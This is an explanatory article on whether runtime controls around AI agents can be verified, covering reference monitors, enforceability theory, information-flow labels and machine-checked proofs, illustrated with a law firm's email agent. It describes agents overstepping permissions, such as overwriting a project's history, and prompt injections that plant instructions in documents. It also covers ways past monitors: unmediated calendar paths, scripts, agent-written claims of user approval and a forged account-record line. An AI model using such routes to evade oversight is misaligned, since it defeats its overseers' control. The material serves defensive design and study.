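# Whether runtime policy enforcement on AI agents can be verified: proofs, audit evidence, attestation and the limits of proving containment

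## What must be shown before a runtime control counts as verified?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on files, networks or other systems. Each operation the agent proposes is an action, and an effect is a change or disclosure outside the agent that results from an action. Organisations that let agents work unsupervised usually put a runtime control around them, which is any mechanism that limits an agent's actions while the agent runs. The control applies a policy, the written rules on what the agent may do. Its core component, the monitor, allows or denies each proposed action under those rules.

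Verifying a runtime control involves several questions, and it is easy to mistake a yes to one for a yes to all. A proof about the monitor's code supports a different conclusion from a signed statement of which program a machine has loaded. For example, a law firm runs an agent that may read one case folder and email one outside lawyer, and may do nothing else. Someone at the firm asks it to summarise the week's new documents and send the summary to that lawyer.

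### From model output to delivered email

The model produces only text. Part of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here `send_email`) and fills in its arguments, which are the recipient, subject and body. The agent framework, an ordinary program around the model, picks out the tool call and runs the email tool's code. To reach the network, that code has to make system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a connection. If the firm keeps the agent in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, the data then leave through a virtual network device that the host machine provides. A network gateway passes them on to a mail server, which delivers the message, and after that nobody at the firm can recall it.

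A check could sit at any of these points, and it would have different things to go on at each.

The earliest point at which a control can check the agent is the text it writes. The firm could have a second language model, called a model-based monitor, read that text and judge whether the plan looks acceptable. But the agent can write that it is sending a summary to the outside lawyer while the recipient field holds a different address. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) addresses this gap by treating the agent's explanation as an untrusted claim. Before the action runs, a monitor compares the declared tool, effect and evidence with facts that the application itself holds.

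At the tool call, the monitor has separate fields to work with, so it can check whether the recipient is the permitted one by comparing two strings. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the procedure as a cycle of intercept, evaluate and commit. The monitor suspends the call, computes the state s′ = Δ(s, t) that would result from running call t in state s, and tests s′ against the policy. If the test fails, the monitor discards s′, the system stays in s, and the agent receives feedback on the refusal. Otherwise the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. However, such a monitor handles only what the agent declares as a tool call. As Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS*, it cannot control a script that the agent writes and then runs.

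A check on system calls also covers the script, which must go through the operating system to open any file or connection. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the general form, in which subjects such as users and processes request operations on objects such as files and sockets (a socket is a program's end of a network connection), and the mechanism authorises each request. This suits the case-folder rule very well but the email rule badly. When a program sends an encrypted message to a mail server, the system calls show only a connection to that server and a run of scrambled bytes, and the recipient's address is inside the encrypted data.

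Hempel and colleagues put their monitor one step further out, at the boundary of the virtual machine. It runs on the host, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts all appear as the same few kinds of file and network operation. The agent inside can be closed-source and needs no modification. However, the monitor loses context, because a bare file write does not show which part of the task it served.

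The network gateway is the last point where outgoing traffic can be checked. A gateway that decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again can read both the recipient and the body of a message. KAIROS sends network traffic through a proxy of this type, which can hold a request until a decision arrives. File reads never pass through a gateway, so the firm would need another check to keep the agent out of other clients' folders.

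### Anderson's reference monitor

The usual standard for judging such checks dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The study dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. ItLooked at attacks by a user with legitimate access and hostile aims, who could write and run programs on the machine. An agent that has read a document with an attacker's instructions planted in it (an attack known as prompt injection) is in a similar position, because it is already inside the system and has genuine permissions.

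Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. One can draw the list as a matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. The law firm's agent would have a row with READ under the case folder, SEND under the lawyer's address, and blanks everywhere else.

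Any real mechanism built on this idea must meet three requirements. It must always be invoked because, Anderson reasoned, any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. It must be tamperproof, since a check that the user can alter gives no protection. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, which Anderson's second volume equates with being provable.

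The study's example of failure was a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, even while it worked on a user's behalf. So the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the checking mechanism would make that mechanism 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to analyze completely.

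The current US government catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, contains the three requirements almost word for word. According to csf.tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the entry, the control is in none of the catalogue's baselines, the default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an agency can meet its baseline without a reference monitor.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the tool call to a system-call interface and argues that a rule written in the agent's prompt meets none of the three requirements. The firm's rule, the user's request and the contents of every file the agent opens all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. The paper also distinguishes checks inside individual tools from checks on the process, the running program that all the tools share. A check inside the email tool, for example,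 governs only that tool.

Besides insisting on smallness, Anderson had a low opinion of testing. "Tiger teams" of specialists had been trying to break into supposedly secure systems. A team that breaks in has found a flaw, but if it fails, Anderson wrote, the security of the system is simply unknown. Testing shows how a program behaved on the inputs that were tried. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, now often checked by computer, that a property holds for every input a stated model of the program allows. A test of the email monitor might try fifty recipient strings, while a proof would cover every string the model allows.

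Even with a proof, the guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly but that the proof does not cover. For the email monitor, this would include the processor, the compiler that turned the monitor's source code into a running program, and the software that checked the proof. Usage of the term varies a little. Hempel and colleagues assume that their monitor is correct, so they include it in the trusted base along with the host and the isolation layer. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of an agent framework and lists what must still be trusted after the proof. The second usage shows more clearly how much a proof establishes.

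### Five claims in one

Anderson's requirements concern the mechanism. They leave open whether the matrix holds the right entries. Moon and Varshney name three ways in which a verified control can still let an unsafe effect through once deployed: the proof fails, some effect bypasses the interface that the proof describes, or the policy does not capture the intended rule. Two further worries arise as soon as somebody other than the developer has to rely on the control, namely whether the examined program is the one in use and whether anyone can check its work later. "The control works" therefore splits into five claims:

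1. The monitor's decisions match the written policy.
2. The written policy matches what its authors meant.
3. Every effect passes through the monitor.
4. The code that somebody examined is the code that is running.
5. The records let another party check afterwards what happened.

Each can fail while the other four hold, and the email agent is enough to show it.

One requirement is that the monitor's decisions match the policy. The policy permits one recipient, but the monitor's code checks only the first address on each email. The agent sends the summary to the lawyer with a second address in copy, and the monitor allows it. That decision is wrong even though nothing bypassed the monitor, the running code is the code that reviewers read (they missed the bug), and the log correctly shows both addresses.

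A monitor can also make a wrong decision because its record of earlier events is wrong. The ordered sequence of actions and states in one run is called a trace. In KAIROS, each event in the trace has the form e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v), which gives the channel, the direction (in or out), the operation, the outside object it touches and the content. The monitor decides on the whole trace so far, because the same email may be harmless after one file read and a leak after another. Some rules, called safety properties, have violations that show at a definite point in a single trace and that nothing later can undo. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that blocks an email to an outsider if it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. If the stored record of dependencies is missing a link, the monitor can apply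 the rule correctly and still release the email. The paper's guarantee is therefore explicitly conditional on "faithful observation", which means that the facts the monitor works from must describe what really happened.

A policy can differ from what was intended because of a simple mistake. For example, the partner in charge of a case may want to let an agent email one lawyer, but the person writing the policy enters the email domain of that lawyer's whole firm. The agent then writes to a colleague who has nothing to do with the case, even though the enforcement system works as designed. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such errors from their guarantee and treat writing a correct policy as a separate duty of the policy writer, since runtime enforcement cannot recover a condition that the writer left out.

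A harder case can arise without a clerical error. A document in the case folder contains a planted instruction to send the lawyer the entire folder, including notes the firm wanted to keep to itself. The agent is allowed to read the folder, and the lawyer is the permitted recipient. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for somebody else's purpose. For this reason, Hempel and colleagues separate confinement from authorization. Confinement means that effects leave only through the monitor and only after the monitor releases them. Authorization concerns which effects the monitor should release. They claim a guarantee for confinement but not for authorization, which seems honest because a user's intention can rarely be written down in full beforehand.

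Complete mediation means that every effect passes through the monitor; Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. Suppose the agent also has a calendar tool that can email an invitation with a free-text note to any address, and nobody thought of it as a way to send email. Even if the monitor's code is correct and the policy forbids exactly what the firm wanted to forbid, the monitor never receives the request. An outsider can find the invitation later in the mail server's log, but nothing stopped it from being sent. Containment, the claim that an agent causes no effect outside a stated set whatever it tries, cannot be established while such a path exists. Hempel and colleagues observe that for controls that work on declared tools, complete mediation is an assumption about the deployment and not a property of the mechanism.

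Reviewers may also have examined the wrong program. For example, they may correctly find no faults in version 2 of the monitor while the server still runs version 1, a test build that allows every recipient. Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamperproof matters here too, because an agent that can write to the monitor's configuration file can change the running control mid-task so that it no longer matches the one reviewed. Palumbo and colleagues assume that no policy permits such actions.

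Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures help with the comparison. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file, and it is infeasible to construct a different file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The reviewers can sign the hash of version 2, and the firm can compare the signed hash with the hash of the installed file. A compromised server might report the expected hash even if a different file is installed, so attestation (signed evidence of what a machine has loaded) is usually rooted in hardware.

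Finally, suppose everything worked and the agent sent one email to the right person. Six months later, the client asks the firm to show that nothing else went out. The firm has a text file of the monitor's decisions, but any administrator could have edited it, so the client has little more than the firm's word. The evidence is weaker still if the agent keeps the record itself, which Li and colleagues list among the problems for which operating-system defences have no ready counterpart. A tamper-evident log, which makes later changes to its entries detectable, would answer part of the client's question. It would not by itself establish completeness, meaning that the record contains every event it should. If the firm's system logged only refusals, for instance, every entry could be genuine and the client still could not count the emails sent.

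## Which rules can a monitor enforce?

A monitor has to decide during the run, using the trace so far and the action the agent now proposes. It has no record of what the agent will do next, or of what the agent would have done with other inputs. Rules that depend on that information cannot be enforced, however carefully the monitor is coded. The standard account of this limit is Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which examines what a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and terminates the program just before a violation. Reference monitors and firewalls are both mechanisms of this kind.

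### Monitors that can only stop the run

Schneider treats a policy as a yes-or-no condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. He then derives three restrictions from the monitor's position. The monitor observes one run, so the policy must come down to a test that each run passes or fails by itself. The monitor cannot look ahead, so if a partial run fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too (the agent might stop before it puts things right). And the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A rule P that meets all three is a safety property, which has this formal definition:

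σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ is a run, σ[..i] is its first i steps and τ is any continuation. Every forbidden run therefore contains a step after which no continuation can make the run acceptable. The law firm's rule about recipients meets this condition, because an email to a stranger remains a violation whatever the agent does afterwards.

Rules about the order of actions can qualify as well. Suppose the firm keeps confidential notes in a second folder, and decides that the agent may read them but may send nothing outside the firm afterwards. Schneider's own example is nearly the same rule, and he enforces it with a security automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads the actions one by one. This one needs two states:

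```
             reads a confidential file
  [CLEAN]  ----------------------------->  [READ]

  CLEAN: any other action is allowed; stay in CLEAN
  READ:  any action except an external send is allowed; stay in READ
         external send: no transition exists, so refuse
```

On a short trace it behaves as follows.

| Step | Proposed action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
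| 1 | Read a document in the case folder | CLEAN | allow | CLEAN |
| 2 | Email a summary to the lawyer | CLEAN | allow | CLEAN |
| 3 | Read a confidential note | CLEAN | allow | READ |
| 4 | Save a draft to disk | READ | allow | READ |
| 5 | Email the draft to the lawyer | READ | refuse | run ends |

Steps 2 and 5 propose the same kind of action and differ only in what came before, so the monitor needs one bit of memory to tell them apart. Schneider concedes that some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, such as a rule that a number must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, but he sees no sign that real security policies do.

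The automaton also depends on what counts as a send. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and the definition has to include them all. It would have to include the calendar invitation from the law firm's system.

Safety properties can be enforced together. If the firm runs one monitor for recipients and another for confidential notes, the pair enforces both rules, and making either monitor stricter never breaks a rule. This is also a weakness of the definition, because a monitor that refuses everything enforces every safety property. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, therefore require both soundness, which means that the monitor's output obeys the policy, and transparency, which means that the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed it.

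### Monitors that hold back or add actions

In practice, an agent's monitor usually refuses a single call and lets the run continue. Schneider considered this variant and found that letting the monitor notify the program of a violation, instead of stopping it, makes no additional policies enforceable. Ligatti and colleagues define more powerful monitors. Suppression automata can drop individual actions, insertion automata can insert new ones, and edit automata can do both.

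How much this helps depends on how strictly one defines transparency. On the strict definition, the monitor must pass on each action of a valid run before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if the program may propose any sequence of actions, such a monitor enforces only safety properties, even if it can drop or add actions. To enforce anything more, it would have to alter a run that is invalid so far but that a later action could make valid. It could then no longer pass the valid version through unchanged. A monitor may be able to enforce more if the program has already been restricted. For instance, if a tool has inserted commands to close all open files at every exit of the program, the monitor can let files stay open until then.

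The looser reading lets the monitor delay actions as long as the final output of a valid run is the same. Suppose the firm requires an entry in the case register after every email. A run with an email and no entry breaks the rule, but the next step can repair it, so the rule isn't a safety property. An edit automaton can still enforce it by withholding the email, reporting to the agent that it was sent, and releasing both the email and the entry only once the agent proposes the entry.

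Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that this trick covers a class they call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is any rule that divides a run into complete transactions.

Their example of where it fails is email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the recipient's answer, see how the program responds and then unsend the message. This matters a lot for agents, which typically choose the next call after reading the result of the last one. If the result has to come from outside, the monitor must allow or refuse the action immediately, so in practice it can again enforce only safety properties. File changes inside a virtual machine are easier, because the agent can work on a copy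 of the disk and the monitor can publish the changes at the end.

### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. It is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation by stopping the program, since time keeps passing. The rule becomes enforceable if the limit is measured in execution steps instead of seconds.

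Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this into the theory. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a failure. Two policies show the difference:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed, so it can enforce this.
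- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops first. After a request and three ticks without a delivery the run is still valid. The fourth tick makes it invalid, and the monitor has no power to refuse a tick.

Both are safety properties in Schneider's sense. Basin and colleagues add the requirement that the step that completes a violation must be one the monitor can prevent, and they prove when a monitor exists for a given rule. At the law firm, a monitor outside the mail server can observe incoming mail but, as with clock ticks, cannot prevent it. It therefore cannot enforce "no message from an unknown sender arrives", but it can enforce "after such a message arrives, the agent sends nothing until a person has looked at it".

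Basin and colleagues show that, for rules a finite automaton can express, an algorithm can decide whether a rule is enforceable before anyone builds a monitor, although it may need a great deal of computation in the worst case (the problem is PSPACE-complete). No general algorithm exists for the richer context-free languages, which can describe nesting of any depth.

### Eventual answers and independence from secrets

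The rule "every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, which means that any finite run can still be extended into one that satisfies it. However long a request has waited, the agent could still answer it in the next step. No partial run can therefore prove a violation, so the rule is not a safety property.

Edit automata can't, in general, enforce the rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed. Ligatti and colleagues consider a program that opens resource 1, opens 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, and so on forever. It closes every resource it opens, but one is always open. A monitor that withheld actions until every resource was closed would withhold them forever. With a single resource, the rule is enforceable because each opening and closing forms a transaction. A firm that wants to guarantee that overlapping questions are all eventually answered will probably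 have to settle for a limit on the number of steps, or for an alarm after a deadline.

The rule "What is sent does not depend on the secret" fails for a different reason, and even a monitor that could wait forever could not enforce it. Suppose the confidential notes say whether a client wants to settle or fight, and the agent emails the other side to propose a meeting on Tuesday or Thursday. Agent A always writes Tuesday. Agent B writes Tuesday if the client wants to settle and Thursday if not, so anyone who knows how B chooses can learn the secret from the email. When the client wants to settle, both agents read the same note and send the same email. Their traces are identical, so no test on that trace can accept A and reject B.

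Noninterference is the formal version of the requirement. In its original form, due to Goguen and Meseguer, one must be able to remove the commands of users with high clearance without changing anything that users with low clearance observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, also state a version for systems that may behave differently on the same input, which suits language models better. For a system with the set of possible runs T, it reads:

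for all t₁, t₂ in T there is a t₃ in T with high-in(t₃) = high-in(t₁) and low(t₃) = low(t₂)

The function high-in returns the secret inputs of a run, and low returns everything public. Agent A satisfies the formula, but Agent B does not. B has two runs, (settle, Tuesday) and (fight, Thursday). If t₁ is the first and t₂ is the second, the formula requires a run (settle, Thursday), which B never produces.

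The condition applies to T as a whole. An ordinary trace property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in that set. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's runs is one of those sets. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty. Standard temporal logics, the usual languages for rules about the order of events, refer to one run at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extend these logics so that a formula can compare several runs.

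A monitor's refusals can also break noninterference. Suppose agent C picks the day at random. It has four possible runs and satisfies the formula. If a monitor then refuses Thursday when the client wants to settle and Tuesday when the client wants to fight, only B's two runs remain, so the refusals have created a leak. Refusals cannot break a safety property this way, because removing runs never violates one. A monitor whose refusals depend on confidential data can therefore become a covert channel, which is an unintended path for information.

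A monitor can instead enforce a stricter safety property that rules the leak out. The two-state automaton does this for the notes folder by blocking everything the agent tries to send after it reads the secret, so nothing sent can depend on the secret. Schneider notes that all monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. The stricter property also stops agent A from sending its harmless email. Information-flow labels, which record where data came from, can make this restriction more precise.

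### What undecidability rules out

A broader objection comes from computability theory. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish (the halting problem). Rice's theorem extends this limit to every property of the function a program computes, as long as some programs' functions have the property and others' do not. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) applies computability theory to AI.

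For any program M and input x, the law firm's agent could write a script that runs M on x in a simulation with no network access, then emails the case folder to a stranger. The script sends that email if and only if M halts on x. A checker that could determine whether any given script would ever send such an email could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So no such checker exists, and more computing power would not change that.

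The mathematics is right, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It applies to a procedure that must judge arbitrary programs correctly before they run. A monitor on system calls lets the script start and can enforce the rule without determining whether M halts. If M never halts, the script never reaches the email. If M does halt, the script tries to connect to an address that isn't on the list, and the monitor blocks the connection.

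Researchers on enforcement had already drawn this distinction. Ligatti and colleagues report Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett's result that analysis before execution can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs, while a monitor that can also read the program's text can enforce strictly more. Checks before execution are still possible if they may err on the side of refusal. The firm could reject every script that contains networking code, but it would also reject some scripts in which that code would never have run.

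The argument still applies in two cases. The first is a monitor that treats "run this script" as a single action. If the monitor cannot control what the script does afterwards, it has to predict it, and the theorem rules out exact prediction. Checking at the system-call level avoids this problem but loses context, as the KAIROS design illustrates. The second is a rule whose test may not be computable. Ligatti and colleagues require that a program can always decide whether a finite trace obeys the rule. "No email to an address off the list" meets that condition, but "No email that ends up harming the client" does not obviously do so, because nobody has written down a computable test for harm. The argument does not rule out containment, but containment gives no guarantee against harm from effects inside the stated set.

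### Temporal rules on recorded agent runs

The discussion so far covers which rules a monitor could enforce if its trace recorded what the rule mentions. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how often traces meet that condition. They replayed recorded runs from public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to data and elapsed time, and did not run any agents themselves. AgentDojo supplied prompt-injection attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. STAC supplied 483 attacks built from chains of calls that each look innocent.

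Five general rules required approval before the agent could delete something, switch off a protection, commit money, export data or operate a device. On STAC, they caught the final harmful step in 347 chains (71.8%). Two other monitoring engines, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347, so the figure is unlikely to result from a programming error.

The detailed AgentDojo results come from GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, with 6,680 attacked runs and only 123 benign ones. The table also covers two narrower rules based on where a payee or recipient came from.

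| Rule | AgentDojo runs | Fires on successful attacks | Fires on benign runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five approval rules together | all four areas | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Approval before any payment | banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payee already in account data | banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Approval before any export | office work | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Recipient already in directory data | office work | 39.2% | 10.9% |

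Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are, so these figures don't measure it. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, about one in every 42 alarms would be a real attack at the rates in the first row. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the general rules are suitable for sorting runs for human review but not for blocking actions.

They explain that the rules had almost no history to work with. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs for GPT-4o contains an approval, and none could, because the user speaks only once, at the start. "No payment without earlier approval" then becomes "no payment", which a simple keyword list could enforce. Only three STAC chains contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose rules tell the agent to ask first, 52.5% of the runs have an approval in the right place.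 So the gap comes from the design of the attack benchmarks. None of the three sets of labelled runs they replayed has real timestamps either, so they had to write their own logs to test rules such as "export only within 24 hours of consent".

Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, is partly available, and it helps. In the banking runs, an attacker's account number typically appears only in the text of a planted message, while a genuine supplier's appears in the transaction history. The payee rule uses this difference, and across 700 benign banking runs from many models it removed 75 false alarms and added none.

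The rule's first version trusted any text formatted like an account record. When the researchers planted a line in that format naming the attacker, the rule cleared 94% of the banking attacks it had previously flagged, and the same trick worked on 99% of the office attacks. They then changed the rule to trust a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The trick no longer worked in any case, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions give identical results on runs without this attack, so a benchmark that omits it cannot show which version is sound. The new version would still fail against an attacker who can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

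The study measured whether a rule fires on a recorded run, which does not show how an agent would behave after a refusal. A rule may also fire too late. In the GPT-4o runs, a rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and only at that call in a further 17.7%.

Even with better records, the rules would still miss some cases. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than chance. Most of the unsafe records are unsafe because of what the text says, such as bad advice or a private detail, and the list of actions looks the same with or without that content.

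## Why is a low-level control easier to reason about than a reading of intent?

A language model can judge what a message means, which rules based on lists of actions cannot do, and companies now sell monitors that use this ability. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes one that Google offers in preview, in which a judge model compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. In Google's example, a finance agent works under a single rule, that quarterly results may go only to company addresses before the earnings release. The judge allows an email to the controller and refuses one to an outside investor. It also refuses when hidden text in a planning document leads the agent to try to delete draft files, because the user never asked for that.

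An advantage of using a judge to read intent is that nobody had to write a rule about deletions. But Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends using it alongside other controls. A rule over files and connections is far less flexible, though people can prove things about this kind of control.

### Defined operations and undefined intentions

A low-level rule has a short list of cases. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime control from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities that reduces what an agent does in a terminal to eleven kinds of operation, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. The number of possible file names and network addresses is unlimited, but the policy refers to them only through lists and labels. Anyone proving a fact about the policy therefore has eleven cases to work through.

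Such a rule also gives the same decision every time for the same action in the same state. A reviewer who finds a wrong decision can reproduce it, fix the rule and know that this input will not fail again. Sistla and colleagues observed that the model-based monitor they tested could give different verdicts on the same recorded run. Removing the randomness would make its verdicts repeatable, but a reviewer would still have no practical way to work out its verdict on every possible wording.

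A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, such as "No file with the label Secret leaves the machine." "The monitor blocks every action that the agent intends as harm" is not precise enough, because people do not agree on what intent is. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, reports that British courts have consistently avoided defining intent for juries and leave it to the jurors' good sense. One likely reason is the treatment of side effects. A man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die. The law calls this oblique intent, and in some cases it is enough for murder.

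*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of intent for AI systems that leads to a different answer. Roughly, an agent intends outcome o with action a if some other action a′ would be just as good for the agent once a′ was guaranteed to cause o too. If the bomber were sure of the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends to get the money. If the deaths were guaranteed anyway, he would still plant it, so by this test he does not intend them.

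The same disagreement could easily arise at the law firm. Suppose its agent has read that a case folder contains confidential notes, but emails the whole folder outside the firm because that is quicker than picking out the relevant documents. Whether the agent intended to disclose the notes depends on the definition of intent. Under any definition, the email breaks a rule that the notes may not leave the firm.

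Even an agreed definition of intent might be of little use to a monitor. Ward and colleagues' definition depends on the agent's own model of the world and on what it would do in different circumstances, but a monitor can observe only the current run. They also offer a version based only on behaviour, which matches the original if the agent is optimal across a wide range of changed situations. That version could support an experiment on an agent before deployment, but it doesn't give a monitor a way to decide about a single email.

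A model-based monitor can check whether the user authorised an action without settling what intent is. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the AI company Anthropic built such a monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code. The judge model treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This check is narrower than a reading of intent, but it still requires interpretation. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

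The judge also reads text from the agent it is judging, and the agent can write that the user has already approved an action. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages and tool outputs, leaving the judge only the user's messages and the tool calls. Putting the removed text back made the judge worse at catching overreach. The judge missed the least when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for. The agent still writes the tool calls, including any scripts inside them, and Sistla and colleagues found that the monitor failed to detect attacks hidden in scripts.

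An agent also chooses its system calls, but the operating system carries out the same call that the monitor records, so the agent cannot disguise a request to open a file as something else. Hempel and colleagues can therefore claim that confinement at the virtual machine's boundary holds regardless of why the agent produces an effect.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow labels allow a finer rule for the firm's confidential notes than the two-state monitor does. Each file or message carries a label, and the labels are ordered by ⊑, from less to more restrictive. Data made from two sources take the join (⊔) of the sources' labels, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Dorothy Denning set out this lattice model in 1976, and KAIROS and Tether follow it.

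Tether's test policy uses a pair of labels. Confidentiality runs Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and integrity runs Trusted < Untrusted. If a program merges a sensitive file from a trusted source with a public web page from an untrusted one, the result is

(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

so the merged file has the restrictions of both. Labels can take other forms. *APPA* (2026), which applies them to tool calls, uses a set R and a trust level t, and combines two labels as (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)). If R lists the permitted recipients, a summary of one document for Ann and Bob and another for Bob and Carol may go only to Bob.

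Data is hard to follow through the agent because the model mixes everything in its context, the text it currently works from. Hempel and colleagues say the labels in KAIROS are approximate by design because it observes what enters and leaves the agent but cannot inspect what happens in between. Tether gives the context a label, T, which rises with everything the agent reads. When the agent then writes to a file, the file's label rises at least to T. A command that copies one file to another without displaying it does not change T, and the destination file receives only the source file's label.

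### An upload that Tether allows once and then refuses

Tether runs a command in isolation and checks what it does instead of trying to predict it. A component called Isolate runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, so the command can read the real files but its changes go to a temporary area. Isolate records the system calls, while a proxy holds outgoing network requests. From these records, Isolate infers a sequence of the eleven operations, which Sistla and colleagues call abstract actions. The monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the labels. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the file changes to the real disk. Otherwise it discards them. The monitor has to decide on a network request while the command is still running, based on the actions seen so far.

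In the worked example, an agent may read a company's inventory for local checks and may upload a status report to GitHub, but the inventory must stay private. The upload rule is

uploadNet(src, dest) is allowed if σ(src) ⊑ Public

where σ(src) is the label on the file's content. The agent proposes three commands.

| Step | Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
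|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | uploadNet(report, GitHub) | Public | allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | uploadNet(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | refuse | Sensitive |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical. Tether can distinguish them because the copy in step 2 changed the report's label, and the label would have carried through any number of intermediate files. A second report made from a public template keeps its Public label, so the agent can still upload it.

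Labels work better here than a log of past events. Sistla and colleagues compare their design with Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services that searches such a log. Without labels on files, a Dogwood rule needs a separate pattern for each route from the inventory to the upload. With m ways of copying and chains of up to k copies, this takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three ways of copying and chains of up to four copies require 120 patterns, none of which matches a chain of five. One broad rule could block the upload of any file written after the inventory was read, but it would also block the harmless report.

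Labels lose some precision. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether counts this as a transfer of data between them, even if the script wrote something unrelated. Sistla and colleagues chose to overestimate the flow because it is impossible in general to reconstruct it exactly from system calls, and a missed transfer would be worse than a false alarm.

### What the proofs cover and what the tests cover

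Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language inside Lean 4, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. The proofs are about the same definition that runs as the monitor, so nobody has to show that two versions of the policy agree.

Some of the proofs apply to any policy written in the language. They show that adding a permissive rule cannot undo a refusal, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action changes neither labels nor privileges. Other proofs apply only to the 24-rule policy from the experiments. They establish seven properties, including that secret data never enter the agent's context, that sensitive data go only to local hosts and the application's own services, and that the agent cannot gain administrator rights after it has read sensitive or untrusted data.

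The argument that the context's confidentiality label never rises above Sensitive, which is half of the first property, is short enough to give here:

1. At the start, the label is at or below Sensitive.
2. Only two of the eleven actions change it, reading a file and receiving a network response. Each replaces T with T ⊔ ℓ, where ℓ is the label on the new data.
3. The policy allows these actions only if ℓ's confidentiality is at or below Sensitive.
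4. The join of two levels at or below Sensitive is itself at or below Sensitive, so no permitted action breaks the property, and by induction no sequence of them does.

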